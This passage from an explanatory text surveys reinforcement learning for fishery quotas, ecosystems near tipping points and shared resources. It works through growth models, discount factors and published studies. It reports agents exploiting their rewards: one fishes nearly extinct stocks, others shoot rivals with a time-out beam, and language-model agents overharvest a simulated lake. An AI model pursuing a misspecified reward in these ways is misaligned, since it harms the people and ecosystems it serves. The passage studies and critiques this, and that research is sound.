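An RL agent that advises a grid operator is safer than one that controls the grid directly only if the operator can recognise bad advice. Several of the mistakes described above would be hard to spot because the recommended action looks harmless in the accompanying simulation. The European project AI4REALNET (2026) is developing an assistant that combines RL agents with a human interface and an alarm function. Grid2Op's settings include a target time for such alarms, so designers can reward an agent for warning the operator a set number of time steps before a failure.

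## Setting fishing quotas

Fishery managers must set quotas for animals that nobody can count directly, using growth models that may be badly wrong. These models are less reliable than the equations grid operators use to predict the effect of opening a switch. Fisheries are still a useful test of RL because the simplest fishery problem has an exact solution that researchers can compare with what an agent has learned.

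### A stock that regrows

The textbook model measures a fish stock as a share of the largest population that its habitat can support. If fishing leaves a stock of s this year, next year's stock before fishing is

f(s) = s + rs(1 − s)

The growth rate r describes how fast a very small population increases. With r = 0.3, a very small stock with plenty of food grows by almost 30% in a year, while a stock near 1 hardly grows because food is scarce. The yearly growth, rs(1 − s), is greatest at s = 0.5, where it equals 0.075. Fishery scientists call this amount the maximum sustainable yield, because the stock cannot replace a larger catch every year.

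The manager could allow the same catch every year. Under a second rule, constant mortality, the fleet catches the same share of the stock each year. Under a third, constant escapement, the fleet catches everything above a target stock and nothing when the stock is below it. If fishing costs nothing and future catches count as much as present ones, constant escapement with a target of 0.5 is the best rule for this model. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues note that aiming for a target stock remains optimal when growth varies randomly.

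Suppose the manager believes r is 0.4 when it is really 0.3, and so expects yearly growth of 0.1 at s = 0.5. The table shows the results of using this estimate in each rule, starting from a stock of 0.5.

| Rule | Setting | Stock after fishing, in the long run | Yearly catch, in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed catch | 0.1 every year | 0 | 0 |
| Constant mortality | One-sixth of the stock | 0.33 | 0.067 |
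| Constant escapement | Everything above 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.075 |

The fixed catch exceeds the stock's maximum growth, so the stock declines, slowly at first and then faster because a smaller stock grows less. It falls to 0.37 after five years and 0.18 after ten, and in the 13th year fewer fish remain than the quota allows. Constant escapement does no damage because its target of 0.5 is the same for any r and its quota depends on how many fish are actually there.

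The drawback of constant escapement is that it closes the fishery whenever the stock is below the target. After a fall to 0.1, this stock would need eight years without fishing to recover above 0.5. *Pretty Darn Good Control* (Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, 2023) reports that managers seldom use constant escapement except for salmon and related fish. Most US fisheries use some form of constant mortality, with a margin below the model's estimate of the highest rate the stock can sustain.

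### What the discount factor does to the quota

A target of 0.5 is best only for a manager who values a catch in the distant future as much as one today. With a discount factor γ below 1, leaving one more unit of fish in the water costs one unit of catch now and adds f′(s) = 1 + r(1 − 2s) units next year, which are worth γf′(s) today. The best target is where the two are equal:

γf′(s) = 1

With r = 0.3 and γ = 0.95, f′(s) has to be about 1.053, which gives a target of 0.41. The yearly catch falls from 0.075 to 0.073 in exchange for an extra 0.09 in the first year. The table gives the best target for two growth rates.

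| Discount factor per year | Target with r = 0.3 | Target with r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.31 | 0 |

A target of zero means catching every fish immediately. With r = 0.05, the stock grows by at most 5% a year, but at γ = 0.9 it would have to grow by 11% to offset a year of discounting. Catching a full stock of 1 immediately earns 1. Catching half and then taking the maximum sustainable yield of 0.0125 every year earns only 0.5 + 0.1125, or about 0.61. In this model, no stock is worth keeping if γ is below 1/(1 + r).

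The economics of this result goes back to *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (Clark, 1973). If a species' population grows more slowly than money invested elsewhere, an owner who maximises profit may do best by catching and selling every animal and investing the proceeds. The paper applied this reasoning to blue whales, which reproduce very slowly.

The assumptions matter. If the last fish cost more to find than they sell for, fishing stops before the stock is gone, although a rising price for a rare species can offset the cost. In *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser found that when benefits do not rise in proportion to the catch, extinction can be optimal if the interest rate exceeds the species' growth potential, but only if the stock is small to begin with. A species that is already depleted may meet that last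 condition.

RL designers often treat the discount factor as a technical setting. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues, for example, describe it as helping the training program find policies that pay off within about 1/ln(1/γ) steps, which is roughly 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 19 for γ = 0.95. An engineer might lower γ to make training more stable, but in a fishery this also changes how many fish the agent leaves in the sea. Applying a factor of 0.99 per month instead of per year has a similar effect, because it amounts to about 0.89 per year, which would lower the target for the faster-growing stock from 0.48 to 0.29. An agent that caught every fish in its first year could therefore have correctly solved the problem it was given, because nobody had thought of the discount factor as part of the objective and it was set wrongly.

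Choosing γ is partly an ethical decision, because it determines how much weight to give the catches of people not yet born. Ekeland and Sumaila, in *Sustainable fisheries management*, conclude that fairness between generations calls for subtracting the human population's rate of renewal from the discount rate. With r = 0.3, a discount rate of 5% and a renewal rate of 2%, this would raise the target from about 0.42 to 0.45.

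### An agent trained without the formula

Lapeyrolerie and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn the optimal textbook policy, constant escapement with a target of 0.5, without access to the growth formula. Each year the agent observed the stock and set a quota. They used TD3, an actor-critic algorithm that trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates to counteract overestimation.

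Across 100 simulations with random growth, the agent's total reward was indistinguishable from that of the optimal policy. However, the agent left slightly more fish than necessary, and its quotas were furthest from the optimum when the stock was very large. The simulations rarely reached such stocks, so these mistakes had almost no effect on the average reward. Training was therefore unlikely to correct them, and a test based on average reward would not have revealed them. The researchers could see them only because the problem was simple enough to plot the agent's policy next to the correct one.

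They then applied the trained agent to stock estimates for Argentine hake from 1986 to 2014. The stock fell markedly over this period, while catches declined only slowly. The agent would have set a quota below the actual catch every year and eventually closed the fishery until the stock recovered.

This comparison cannot show what would have happened under the agent's quotas. The agent set each year's quota from the stock that historical fishing had left, so its lower quota in 1986 had no effect on the stock it used in 1987. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether the hake would have recovered. The comparison also provides little evidence about RL in particular, because a manager using plain constant escapement would also have closed the fishery once the stock fell below the target. With either method, the recommended quota depends on the estimated size of the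 unfished stock.

### Two fished species and a predator

RL is more useful where no exact solution exists. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues simulated four fisheries of increasing complexity. The first has one species, which can collapse suddenly if its numbers get too low (a tipping point, the subject of the next section). The other three have two competing species, X and Y, and a predator, Z, that eats both. The yearly growth of X is

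rX(1 − X/K) − βZX²/(c² + X²) − kXY + random variation

The first term is the standard growth term, where K is the largest stock that the habitat can support. The second term is predation, which levels off when X is abundant because each predator can eat only a limited amount. The third term is competition with Y. The fleet catches only X in the second fishery, and both X and Y in the third. The fourth fishery is like the third, except that the growth rate of X falls by half over 100 years, as a simple stand-in for climate change.

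Each simulation lasted up to 200 years but ended early if any species' population fell below 0.05, compared with a natural range of about 0.5 to 1. The reward was the total catch, minus a penalty of 100/t for such a near-extinction in year t. The researchers trained an agent with PPO for at most an hour and compared it with the best constant-mortality and constant-escapement rules they found in a grid search. For the fisheries with two fished species, the grid had 2,601 combinations, each tested in 100 simulations.

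| Simulated fishery | Result over 100 test simulations |
|---|---|
| One species | RL learned a policy close to constant escapement; constant mortality did considerably worse |
| Three species, one fished | All the methods performed about equally well |
| Three species, two fished | RL did best, followed by constant mortality and then constant escapement |
| The same, with slower growth over time | Same order, with a similar lead for RL |

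In the last fishery, the fixed rules often led to a near-extinction, while the RL policy seldom did. The species that nearly died out was usually the predator, which nobody was fishing. The agent learned something like constant escapement, but with targets that depended on the other species. When the predator became scarce, the agent reduced fishing for X and Y, which left the predator more to eat.

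The fixed rules could not do this, since each one sets the catch of a species from that species' stock alone. The experiment therefore compares a policy that uses three measurements with rules that use one at a time. A constant-escapement rule with a simple adjustment for the predator might have closed much of the gap, but the study did not test one. Conventional rules are also becoming more flexible. *Dynamic harvest control rules for fish stocks with time-varying productivity* (2026) compares rules for three stocks and finds that adaptive ones can maintain more biomass when productivity is low and increase the catch when it improves. Such rules would be a stronger baseline in the fourth fishery than a fixed rule.

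The penalty for near-extinction also affected the results. It is 10 in year 10 but only 0.5 in year 200, about what X could regrow in two good years without predators or competitors. Under this reward, the best constant-mortality rule led to near-extinction in a large share of the simulations because its larger catches outweighed the penalty. Fishing at 80% of that rate was much safer but earned a considerably lower reward. A fisheries agency might well prefer the safer rule, in which case the reward did not reflect the agency's priorities. The RL policy did better on both catch and survival, so its advantage probably does not depend on the exact penalty.

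Montealegre-Mora and colleagues also varied the parameters of the fourth fishery randomly, with a standard deviation of up to 20%, and RL still outperformed constant escapement. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on one particular choice of parameters. But they trained a new agent for every variation, so they did not test whether an agent trained on one fishery works on another. They suggest training agents on a range of models as a next step.

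### Heavy fishing at very low stocks

The single-species agent in the same study had a more worrying flaw than TD3's cautious quotas at high stocks. It correctly recommended no fishing when the stock was just below the escapement target, but recommended heavy fishing again at some much lower stock levels.

Montealegre-Mora and colleagues think the agent learned to fish a nearly extinct stock early in training, when its poor policies often brought the stock that low. If a collapse is about to end the simulation anyway, catching the remaining fish first earns more reward. As the policy improved, the stock almost never fell that low, so the agent had little new experience to correct the habit. They consider the range just below the target, where the agent allows no fishing, more important because it normally keeps the stock from falling further.

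A real stock can fall below that range for reasons missing from the simulator, such as a disease or an unusually warm year. In the textbook fishery with r = 0.3, suppose the stock drops to 0.1 and a policy with this kind of flaw takes half the remaining fish each year. The stock cannot recover, because it grows by less than 30% a year. Under constant escapement, the fishery would reopen after eight years. The two policies would still score the same in a hundred test simulations where the stock never fell below 0.3.

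Designers can start some training simulations from very low stocks, so that the agent has to learn to deal with them. They can also add a safety shield like those for power grids. The shield could be one line of code that sets the quota to zero when the stock falls below a set level, but it would rely on the same survey as the agent.

### Surveys with errors

In the four fisheries above, the manager knows the exact size of every stock, and the fleet catches exactly what the manager decides. Neither is realistic. According to *Leveraging statistical models to improve pre-season forecasting and in-season management* (2025), recreational anglers exceeded the 2023 catch limit for gag, a Gulf of Mexico fish, even though managers had cut the season from 214 days to 49.

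Constant escapement is particularly sensitive to survey errors. In the textbook fishery, the stock grows to 0.575 before fishing, and the correct quota is 0.075. If a survey overestimates the stock by 10%, at 0.6325, the quota becomes 0.1325, which is 77% too large. An accurate survey the next year would then find a stock of 0.517 and allow a catch of only 0.017. The stock survives, but the fleet's income varies sharply from year to year. Under constant mortality, the same survey error makes the quota 10% too large.

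Even if a manager could measure the total weight of fish perfectly, the stock would be only partially observable. A stock of 100 kg could be 1,000 young fish or 50 old ones, and the two would grow and reproduce very differently. The manager could distinguish them at almost no extra cost by using the average weight of the fish in the survey nets.

### Walleye lakes in Alberta

In *Using Machine Learning to Inform Harvest Control Rule Design*, Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2025) tested how much this second measurement helps. They simulated walleye, a popular sport fish, in Alberta, Canada. The province manages about 30 walleye lakes with a special licence that limits the total catch, and managers currently set each limit using indicators from autumn netting surveys.

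The simulated population has 20 age classes. Each year has a 2.5% chance of producing 10 to 30 times the usual number of young fish, since walleye numbers in these lakes depend heavily on such rare years. The policy observes the total weight of the stock and, in one version, the average weight per fish. Both measurements have random errors with a standard deviation of 10%. Each simulation lasts 1,000 years, long enough to include about 25 exceptional years.

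The researchers trained and scored the policies on three objectives. The first was the total catch. The second was the sum of each year's catch raised to the power 0.6, which rewards steady catches. Two years with a catch of 1 score 2, while a catch of 2 in one year and nothing in the other scores about 1.5. The third counted only fish more than ten years old, as a trophy angler might. The table gives the average scores over 500 simulations. The precautionary rule allows no fishing below one stock size and a constant share of the stock to be caught above a larger one, with the share rising gradually between the two.

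| Policy | Total catch | Steady catch | Trophy fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant mortality | 237.3 | 400.6 | 96.4 |
| Precautionary rule, standard settings | 228.6 | 364.6 | 91.3 |
| Precautionary rule, optimised settings | 252.8 | 401.7 | 88.5 |
| RL, stock only | 250.3 | 402.4 | 92.7 |
| RL, stock and average weight | 249.5 | 391.3 | 126.9 |

RL did not increase total catch beyond what a well-tuned conventional rule achieved. Optimising the precautionary rule's settings, which by default follow Canadian government guidance, increased the catch by about 11%. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues describe most of the scores for total catch as essentially equal because luck in the exceptional years makes the catch vary by much more than the scores differ. But an average over 500 simulations is accurate to about one unit, so constant mortality really does yield 5% to 6% less than the best policies.

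Observing the average weight made no useful difference to the total catch, which surprised the researchers, and the agent that observed it did slightly worse when the goal was a steady catch. Extra information cannot harm an optimal policy, because the policy can ignore it, so the training must have failed to find one. The researchers suspect that the policy reacted too strongly to noise in the measurements and suggest giving it a moving average of the weights. Neither RL policy had a memory or a window of past surveys, so each set the catch from that year's survey alone.

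For trophy fish, the agent that used both measurements scored 32% more than the best conventional rule. When an exceptional year added many young fish, the average weight fell and the agent restricted fishing. Once those fish had grown, typically 8 to 15 years later, it allowed intense fishing, in one case about 75% of the stock in a single year. A rule based on the total weight of the stock cannot time the catch this way.

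The 32% figure may slightly overstate RL's advantage. Constant mortality is a special case of the precautionary rule, so the optimised precautionary rule should have scored at least as well on trophy fish. It scored lower, which means the search had not found the rule's best settings. RL's lead is large enough that it would probably remain after a better search. Anglers might not accept the RL policy, however, because it closes the lakes for years at a time, and the trophy objective gives no value to fishing during those years.

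### From simulation to a fishery authority

Training the walleye agents took 6 million simulated years, while the hake record covers only 29, so an agent's advice depends heavily on the population model in its simulator. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues mention 2025 work by Ju and colleagues on offline RL for fisheries, which learns from recorded data. But catch records have the same gaps as the plant logs described earlier, and a short record will seldom include a recovery from a severe collapse.

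None of the three studies reports that a fishery authority has used an RL policy to set a quota. The Quantitative Fisheries Center's briefing on the walleye project, *Reinforcement Learning Informs Harvest Control Rule Design in Complex Fishery Settings*, describes the project as research that improves the understanding of existing rules. It concludes that RL could not beat the classic solutions for simple aims, such as total or steady catch, but did beat them for more complex ones.

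Authorities have an established way to test such a policy. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Harvest Strategies* (2019) explains that a harvest strategy sets out in advance how catch limits will respond to the condition of the stock, and that a robust one is tested in simulations, called management strategy evaluation, before it is used. Analysts normally compare a few rules they have written themselves. An RL policy could be one more candidate, and Lapeyrolerie and colleagues regard RL as an automated version of the same process, in which the agent also proposes the rules. A fair test would need a different population model from the one the agent trained on, and some simulations that start from a collapsed stock.

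Legislation often leads analysts to consider only rules based on the total weight of the stock. That restriction would exclude the trophy policy, the only one in the walleye study that clearly outperformed the conventional rules. An authority could still use the agent's main idea without adopting its neural network, by writing a rule that protects a large group of young walleye until they reach trophy size. Managers and anglers could read such a rule.

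## Ecosystems near a tipping point

Some ecosystems, unlike the textbook fish stock in the previous section, do not always recover once people stop putting pressure on them. A lake that receives a little more fertiliser each year may stay clear for decades, then fill with algae within a few seasons and remain green even after farmers use less fertiliser. Ecologists call this a regime shift, which *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* (2025) defines as an abrupt and lasting change in how a system is built and how it works. A tipping point is the value of some outside condition, such as temperature, at which the system's long-term behaviour changes. Some regime shifts cannot be reversed on any time scale that matters to a manager.

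### Why recovery takes more than undoing the damage

Lapeyrolerie and colleagues simulated an ecosystem that starts in a good state with an environmental parameter of 0.19, in arbitrary units. As the parameter rises, the ecosystem at first deteriorates only slightly. At about 0.215 the good state ceases to exist, and the ecosystem collapses to a state of around 0.1. Returning the parameter to 0.19 does not restore the good state, and the manager has to lower it further, to about 0.165. This dependence on history is called hysteresis.

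The model derives from a 1977 paper by the ecologist Robert May. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues used a version of it for their single-species fishery. Without fishing, the population X changes each year by

rX(1 − X/K) − pX²/(c² + X²) + random variation

The outside condition here is the predation pressure p. Because predation levels off when prey are abundant, a large population outgrows its losses, while the predators can eat all the animals that a small one adds in a year. With r = K = 1 and c = 0.1, the values in that study, the equation without random variation gives these long-run populations:

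| Predation pressure p | Good state | Threshold | Poor state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.79 | – | – |
| 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| 0.27 | – | – | 0.04 |

When predation p is 0.20, a population above the threshold returns to 0.73 and one below it shrinks to 0.07. The higher stable state disappears at about p = 0.26, but a population can collapse before that. At p = 0.25, one bad year that removes 0.22 is enough to push it below the threshold. Lowering predation then restores the population only if p falls below about 0.18.

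The population also recovers more slowly as the tipping point approaches. It recovers 47% of a small loss within a year at p = 0.20, but only 19% at p = 0.25. Ecologists look for this slowing in monitoring data as an early warning. Chapman, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions*, object that much of this research doesn't address what the manager should do after the warning.

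### An agent against a fixed effort

Lapeyrolerie and colleagues turned their model into a decision problem. The environmental parameter rises by a fixed amount α every year, and the manager can choose an effort A that pushes it back down. The reward for the year is

bX − cA²

where X is the state of the ecosystem, b is the benefit per unit of X, and c now sets the cost of effort. Because the cost grows with the square of the effort, hurrying is expensive. An effort of 4 in a single year costs 16c, while an effort of 1 in each of four years costs 4c and lowers the parameter by the same total.

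The researchers trained an agent with TD3, the algorithm from their fishery experiment, and compared it with a manager whose effort exactly offsets the yearly decline. They simulated each 100 times.

The fixed effort holds the parameter at 0.19, where the good and poor states are both stable. Random variation eventually pushed most of the replicates over the threshold, and the fixed effort was too weak to bring them back. The agent put in much more effort at first, which moved the ecosystem slightly further from the tipping point. Its average reward dropped well below the fixed strategy's, then overtook it at about step 200. The agent made no effort when the ecosystem was in very good condition, increased its effort steeply near the tipping point, and usually kept it up after a collapse until the ecosystem recovered. It abandoned only 3 of the 100 replicates.

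This is good evidence that holding the parameter steady at a dangerous level is a poor strategy, but weaker evidence for RL. A manager who understood hysteresis could work harder for some years to bring the parameter below 0.165, then hold it there. An ecosystem that collapsed by chance would then recover without extra effort. The study did not test such a rule.

Lapeyrolerie and colleagues also had no optimal policy for comparison. They argue that the changing parameter rules out using the classical theory of MDPs. However, next year's parameter depends only on this year's value, α and the effort, so a designer could include it in the state, like the snow in the reservoir example. Dividing each variable into 100 levels gives 10,000 states, few enough for dynamic programming. The resulting policy would have shown how much the agent was losing through the kinks in its own policy, which the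 researchers take as a sign that the agent's policy was not optimal.

The manager acts once a year, so 200 steps represent two centuries. The model doesn't describe a particular ecosystem, and the break-even point could come much sooner in a real one. Still, an agency that reviewed such a policy after ten years might see only its losses.

### When giving up earns the most

Abandoning an ecosystem can be the correct decision under this reward. Suppose that a collapsed ecosystem provides benefits worth 1 a year and a healthy one 10, and that a rescue costs 150 now and takes ten years. With a discount factor of 0.95, the extra 9 a year from then on is worth

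9 × 0.95¹⁰ / (1 − 0.95) ≈ 108

An agent that maximises its return should therefore do nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same benefits are worth about 814, so the rescue is clearly worthwhile. The choice of discount factor can determine whether an ecosystem survives, as it can with fishing quotas.

It's unclear whether the agent stopped trying at the right point. Stopping near zero could partly be behavior left over from early training, like the heavy fishing of nearly extinct stocks described in the previous section.

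A conservation agency might forbid the agent to give up even if it had correctly calculated that a rescue costs too much. The reward penalises a fall from 0.1 to 0 no more than a fall from 1 to 0.9, although the first could mean the extinction of a species. The calculation also depends on the simulator, and if the simulator is too pessimistic, giving up turns a recoverable loss into a permanent one. The agency could require a minimum effort in every state, as a constraint that the agent cannot trade for savings. Some of that money would probably go to hopeless cases, which the agency would have to accept.

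Economic analyses differ on whether a threat of collapse always calls for caution. *Renewable Natural Resources, Regime Shift and Hysteresis* (2025) describes a 1988 analysis by Reed in which a regime shift destroys the whole resource. The best harvest could be smaller or larger than without the threat. A larger harvest can make sense because animals left alive may be lost anyway. In a 2011 analysis by Polasky and colleagues, the shift only slowed the resource's growth, and the best harvest was always more cautious.

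### Learning without a second attempt

Nobody can reset a real ecosystem after a collapse. If ε₁ is the chance of irreversible collapse in the first year, ε₂ the chance in the second, and so on, the probability of still having the ecosystem after T years is

(1 − ε₁) × (1 − ε₂) × … × (1 − ε_T)

A constant risk of 1% a year leaves a 37% chance of survival after a century, and a risk of 0.1% leaves 90%. Average results can hide how such risks accumulate. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a delivery robot that can take a short route through a crowd, with a 1% chance of destruction on each trip, or a longer safe route. The short route earns about 89 points per trip and the safe one 80. But destruction ends all future deliveries, so after 23 trips the safe route has the higher expected total.

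*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) tested how agents cope when they must learn without resets. The experiments used simulated robots, so they bear on ecosystems only by analogy. In one, a robot arm pushed objects around a table. As the targets moved closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended with an object out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. Agents that could start again after each episode learned to avoid this completely. When the researchers added a shelf within the arm's reach to catch the objects, no run ended with an object out of reach, which is strong evidence that irreversibility, not the difficulty of the task, caused the failures. In a separate navigation task, agents using methods designed for safety also became trapped.

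Shaik and Venkataraman call permanent failure inevitable for agents without resets, but their proof assumes that the risk never drops below some fixed level. An agent whose yearly risk started at 1% and halved every year would have about a 98% chance of never failing. Learning to reduce risk that quickly is difficult for an agent that has never seen a failure.

They also tested a safety shield that took over when recovery began to look unlikely. In the navigation task, it reduced the share of trapped runs from 63% to zero for a small trap, but only from 93% to 91% for the largest. In the tabletop task, the program predicted falls accurately, but even a shield with perfect information could not prevent them because the arm could not get in front of a sliding cube. Ecosystem managers may face the same problem if they get a reliable warning only when no available action is strong enough.

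### Management as a source of knowledge

Long before ecologists considered RL, they had adaptive management, a term from the 1970s for managing a real ecosystem in a way that treats each decision as a chance to learn about it. In the formal version, the manager assigns a probability to each of several models and updates these probabilities after every season. Suppose two models of a duck population start with equal probability. The chance of a decline this year is 20% under the first model and 60% under the second. If the population declines, the probability of the second model rises from 50% to 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 75%.

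The United States Fish and Wildlife Service has set duck-hunting rules in this way since 1995. Chapman and colleagues report that the method is becoming less suitable because its population models leave out climate change. Their other examples had to be greatly simplified. On the Tallapoosa River in Alabama, managers spent nearly a decade studying how releases from a hydropower dam affected wildlife, but the formal problem included only three river states and four release plans. A proposal for managing horseshoe crabs in Delaware Bay, whose decline may harm migrating shorebirds, compared only two models.

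All three cases use passive learning, in which managers take the action that looks best and learn from the results. Active learning, like exploration in RL, means choosing some actions partly for the information they provide. Active learning is especially dangerous near a tipping point because crossing the threshold is the surest way to locate it.

Chapman and colleagues match the difficulties of adaptive management with RL methods that might help. The table gives four of these pairs and adds a weakness of each method.

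| Difficulty | RL method | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model is wrong | Robust RL, which prepares for several possible systems | The real system may resemble none of them |
| A cause is hidden | Methods that allow for unmeasured variables | Several explanations may fit the data equally well |
| The reward is unknown | Inverse RL, which infers the reward from past decisions | Past managers may have decided badly |
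| Exploration is costly | Offline RL, or limits on exploration | Records cover only what earlier managers tried |

Hidden causes can make a good policy look harmful. If managers restrict fishing in warm years, and warm water also kills young fish, records that omit temperature will show stocks declining after restrictions. An agent trained on those records could learn to avoid restrictions. Inverse RL has a different weakness because it usually assumes that the people it learns from acted well by their own standards. It could therefore interpret decades of overfishing under political pressure as a preference for small fish stocks.

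Chapman and colleagues see particular promise in "model-free" RL, which learns a policy without first working out which ecological model is correct. But when the agent learns from a simulator, whoever wrote the simulator has already chosen a model. Chapman and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained in a single simulator often fails after small changes, because it has adapted to details such as the units of measurement or episode length.

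### Choosing the best worst case

In the reservoir example, robust RL chose the policy with the best worst case over a range of inflows. For a lake, the uncertainty might be whether a tipping point is nearby. The scores below are invented.

| Restoration policy | Lake declines gradually | Tipping point is near | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Intensive | 70 | 60 | 60 |

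A robust agent chooses intensive restoration. If the lake declines gradually, this choice scores 30 points less than modest restoration. A manager who maximised the expected score would choose modest restoration whenever the probability of a gradual decline was above 4/7, or about 57%. The robust agent would still choose intensive restoration if that probability were 99%, because it plans for the worst case regardless of how likely each model is. Adaptive management can therefore improve a robust policy only when the evidence is strong enough to remove a model from the set.

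As with the reservoir, the protection covers only the models in the set. Suppose a third model is possible, in which intensive work stirs up pollutants from the lake bed and scores 15, while modest restoration scores 50. If the designers have not thought of this, the robust agent will choose intensive work, which does the most damage under that model. If they include it, the worst-case scores become 20 for modest restoration and 15 for intensive work, so the agent switches to modest restoration. This raises its worst-case score by 5 points but lowers its score by 40 if a tipping point is near.

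In some of the robust RL research that Chapman and colleagues cite, the agent instead minimises regret, the gap between a policy's score and the best score available under the same model. The largest regret is 40 for modest restoration and 35 for intensive, so designers using this rule would keep the intensive policy. Designers can also train a second program to search for changes to the simulator that make the agent fail. They then do not have to list every model, but the program can search only among the kinds of change that they allow.

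### A climate that keeps changing

Forest managers cannot reverse climate change the way engineers can recalibrate a drifting sensor or clean a chiller, so a policy may have to work in conditions that no records cover. *BoreaRL* (2025) provides a simulator for managing northern forests as the climate changes. Its agents still struggled when the environment varied fully at random, and the project leaves validation against historical forest records to future work.

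*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes checking whether the environment will change faster than the agent can adapt. The method divides the change forecast over a short period by the largest change from which the agent has recovered in tests. If the ratio exceeds one, a shield tightens the safety limit and permits fewer actions. This could give a manager time to react to steady warming. It would probably help less at a tipping point, where a small change in conditions can cause a collapse even if it was forecast correctly.

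A risk-averse objective is another possible protection. Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues tested one in *Beyond Expected Value* (2026). They used CAPTAIN, a program that selects areas to protect, with data on 583 marine species around New Zealand. They added random disturbances to represent events such as marine heatwaves and trained one version of the agent only on the quarter of episodes with the worst ecological results.

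The paper reports that risk aversion did not improve any measure, although the species counts in its table are mixed. The risk-averse version left 20 species near threatened and two endangered, while the ordinary version left 28 near threatened and none endangered. Each version had only one training run, and the risk-averse one used twice as many episodes per update, so these differences are weak evidence about the effect of risk aversion.

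The test could not have shown a clear benefit from the risk-averse objective, because the simulator contained a single climate scenario and its disturbances were too mild to move any species into a different risk category. For each trained policy, the final counts were identical under all ten test disturbances, so the worst quarter of episodes looked much like the average. Quintero Ossa and colleagues know of no RL method for conservation that anyone has validated under the kind of disturbance climate change produces. They advise users to add more climate scenarios or a wider range of disturbances before relying on a risk-averse objective.

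## Sharing a common resource among people

In the fisheries and ecosystems above, a single manager set the quota or the restoration effort. Many fishing grounds, pastures and aquifers have no such manager, or have one whose rules work only if most users cooperate. Economists call these common-pool resources. *Sustainability is possible despite greed* gives the usual definition, in which each person's harvest leaves less for the others and access is difficult to control.

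Suppose ten boats share a bay, and a ton of fish left in the water this year becomes 1.2 tons next year. If every boat leaves a ton, each can catch 1.2 tons next year instead of 1 ton now. But if just one boat leaves a ton, it can expect to catch only a tenth of the resulting 1.2 tons, because the other nine catch the rest. Each boat therefore earns more by taking the ton now, whatever the others do. As a result, the stock can collapse even though all the crews would prefer to keep it, a problem known as the tragedy of the commons.

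### Twelve agents in an orchard

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) reproduced this tragedy with RL agents. Twelve agents moved around a grid and collected apples for 1,000 steps. Each ran its own deep Q-learning program and earned a reward only for its own apples. At each step, an apple had a 10% chance of regrowing in an empty spot if more than four other apples remained within two cells, a 1% chance if only one or two did, and no chance if none did. An agent could also fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps.

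An agent's own reward is a poor measure of how well the group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues used four other measures. Efficiency is the total number of apples collected per step. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality, so it is 1 if all agents collect the same amount and about 0.08 if one of the twelve agents collects everything. Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect apples, which would be about step 500 for a steady harvest and about step 250 if the apples ran out halfway. Peace is the average number of agents not in a time-out.

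Training went through three phases. For about 900 episodes the agents were clumsy and left enough apples for the orchard to regrow. They then became so good at harvesting that they stripped it by about halfway through each episode, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they moved at random. After about 1,500 episodes, efficiency and sustainability recovered to slightly above their original levels, because the agents had learned to shoot each other with the time-out beam. With several agents in time-out at any moment, the rest could harvest freely without exhausting the trees. With the beam disabled, the learned policies were much less sustainable.

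When only one agent had the beam, it took over a small territory, kept the others out and maintained the apples inside, while the others depleted most of the remaining orchard. On maps with walled regions, inequality was greater when the regions were easier to guard. If one region was also richer than the rest, the first agent to learn to keep others out stayed ahead for the rest of training. An evaluator who looked only at total harvest and sustainability would have rated these outcomes a success despite the inequality.

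Perolat and colleagues point out that their agents cannot bargain, build consensus or appeal to a local official, as people do. Later agents have also sustained a shared resource without shooting. In *Kant-Q* (2026), five agents that learned separately kept the fish in a simulated lake from dying out for all 12 months and caught an average of 113 tons each, but the equality score was only 0.70, and agents took more than a sustainable share in 16% of cases. When an algorithm learned one action for all five agents, each caught 120 tons.

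The lake comes from GovSim, a test for language-model agents that had not been trained for this task. The agents alternate between choosing their harvests and discussing them freely (*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of models sustained the resource in the original tests, mostly because the others reasoned badly about long-term consequences. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five such agents could also write rules and vote on them. They readily drafted laws to expel members when the fishery could not support everyone, but almost never passed them.

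### A planner that divides the pool

A central planner is another way to prevent overuse. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, trained one with RL and tested it on real people. In their game, four players share a pool that starts with 200 units. In each round the planner offers every player a share. The player keeps some of it as income and returns the rest, which grows by 40% on its way back:

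next pool = pool − total offered + 1.4 × total returned

The pool can never exceed 200 and cannot recover from zero. If the planner offers the whole pool, the players together must return 1/1.4 of it, or about 71%, to keep its size constant. Unlike the boats in the bay, players can take only what the planner offers, so the offers work somewhat like quotas.

The researchers compared the RL planner with rules of the form

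offer = w × pool/4 + (1 − w) × pool × (player's last return ÷ all last returns)

With w = 1 everyone gets an equal share, with w = 0 shares are proportional to what each player last returned, and w = 0.5 is a mixture of the two. The table shows one round with invented sums. Each player receives 50 and together they return 100, so the next pool is 140.

| Player | Returned | Kept | Next offer, equal | Next offer, mixed | Next offer, proportional |
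|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 35 | 45.5 | 56 |
| B | 35 | 15 | 35 | 42 | 49 |
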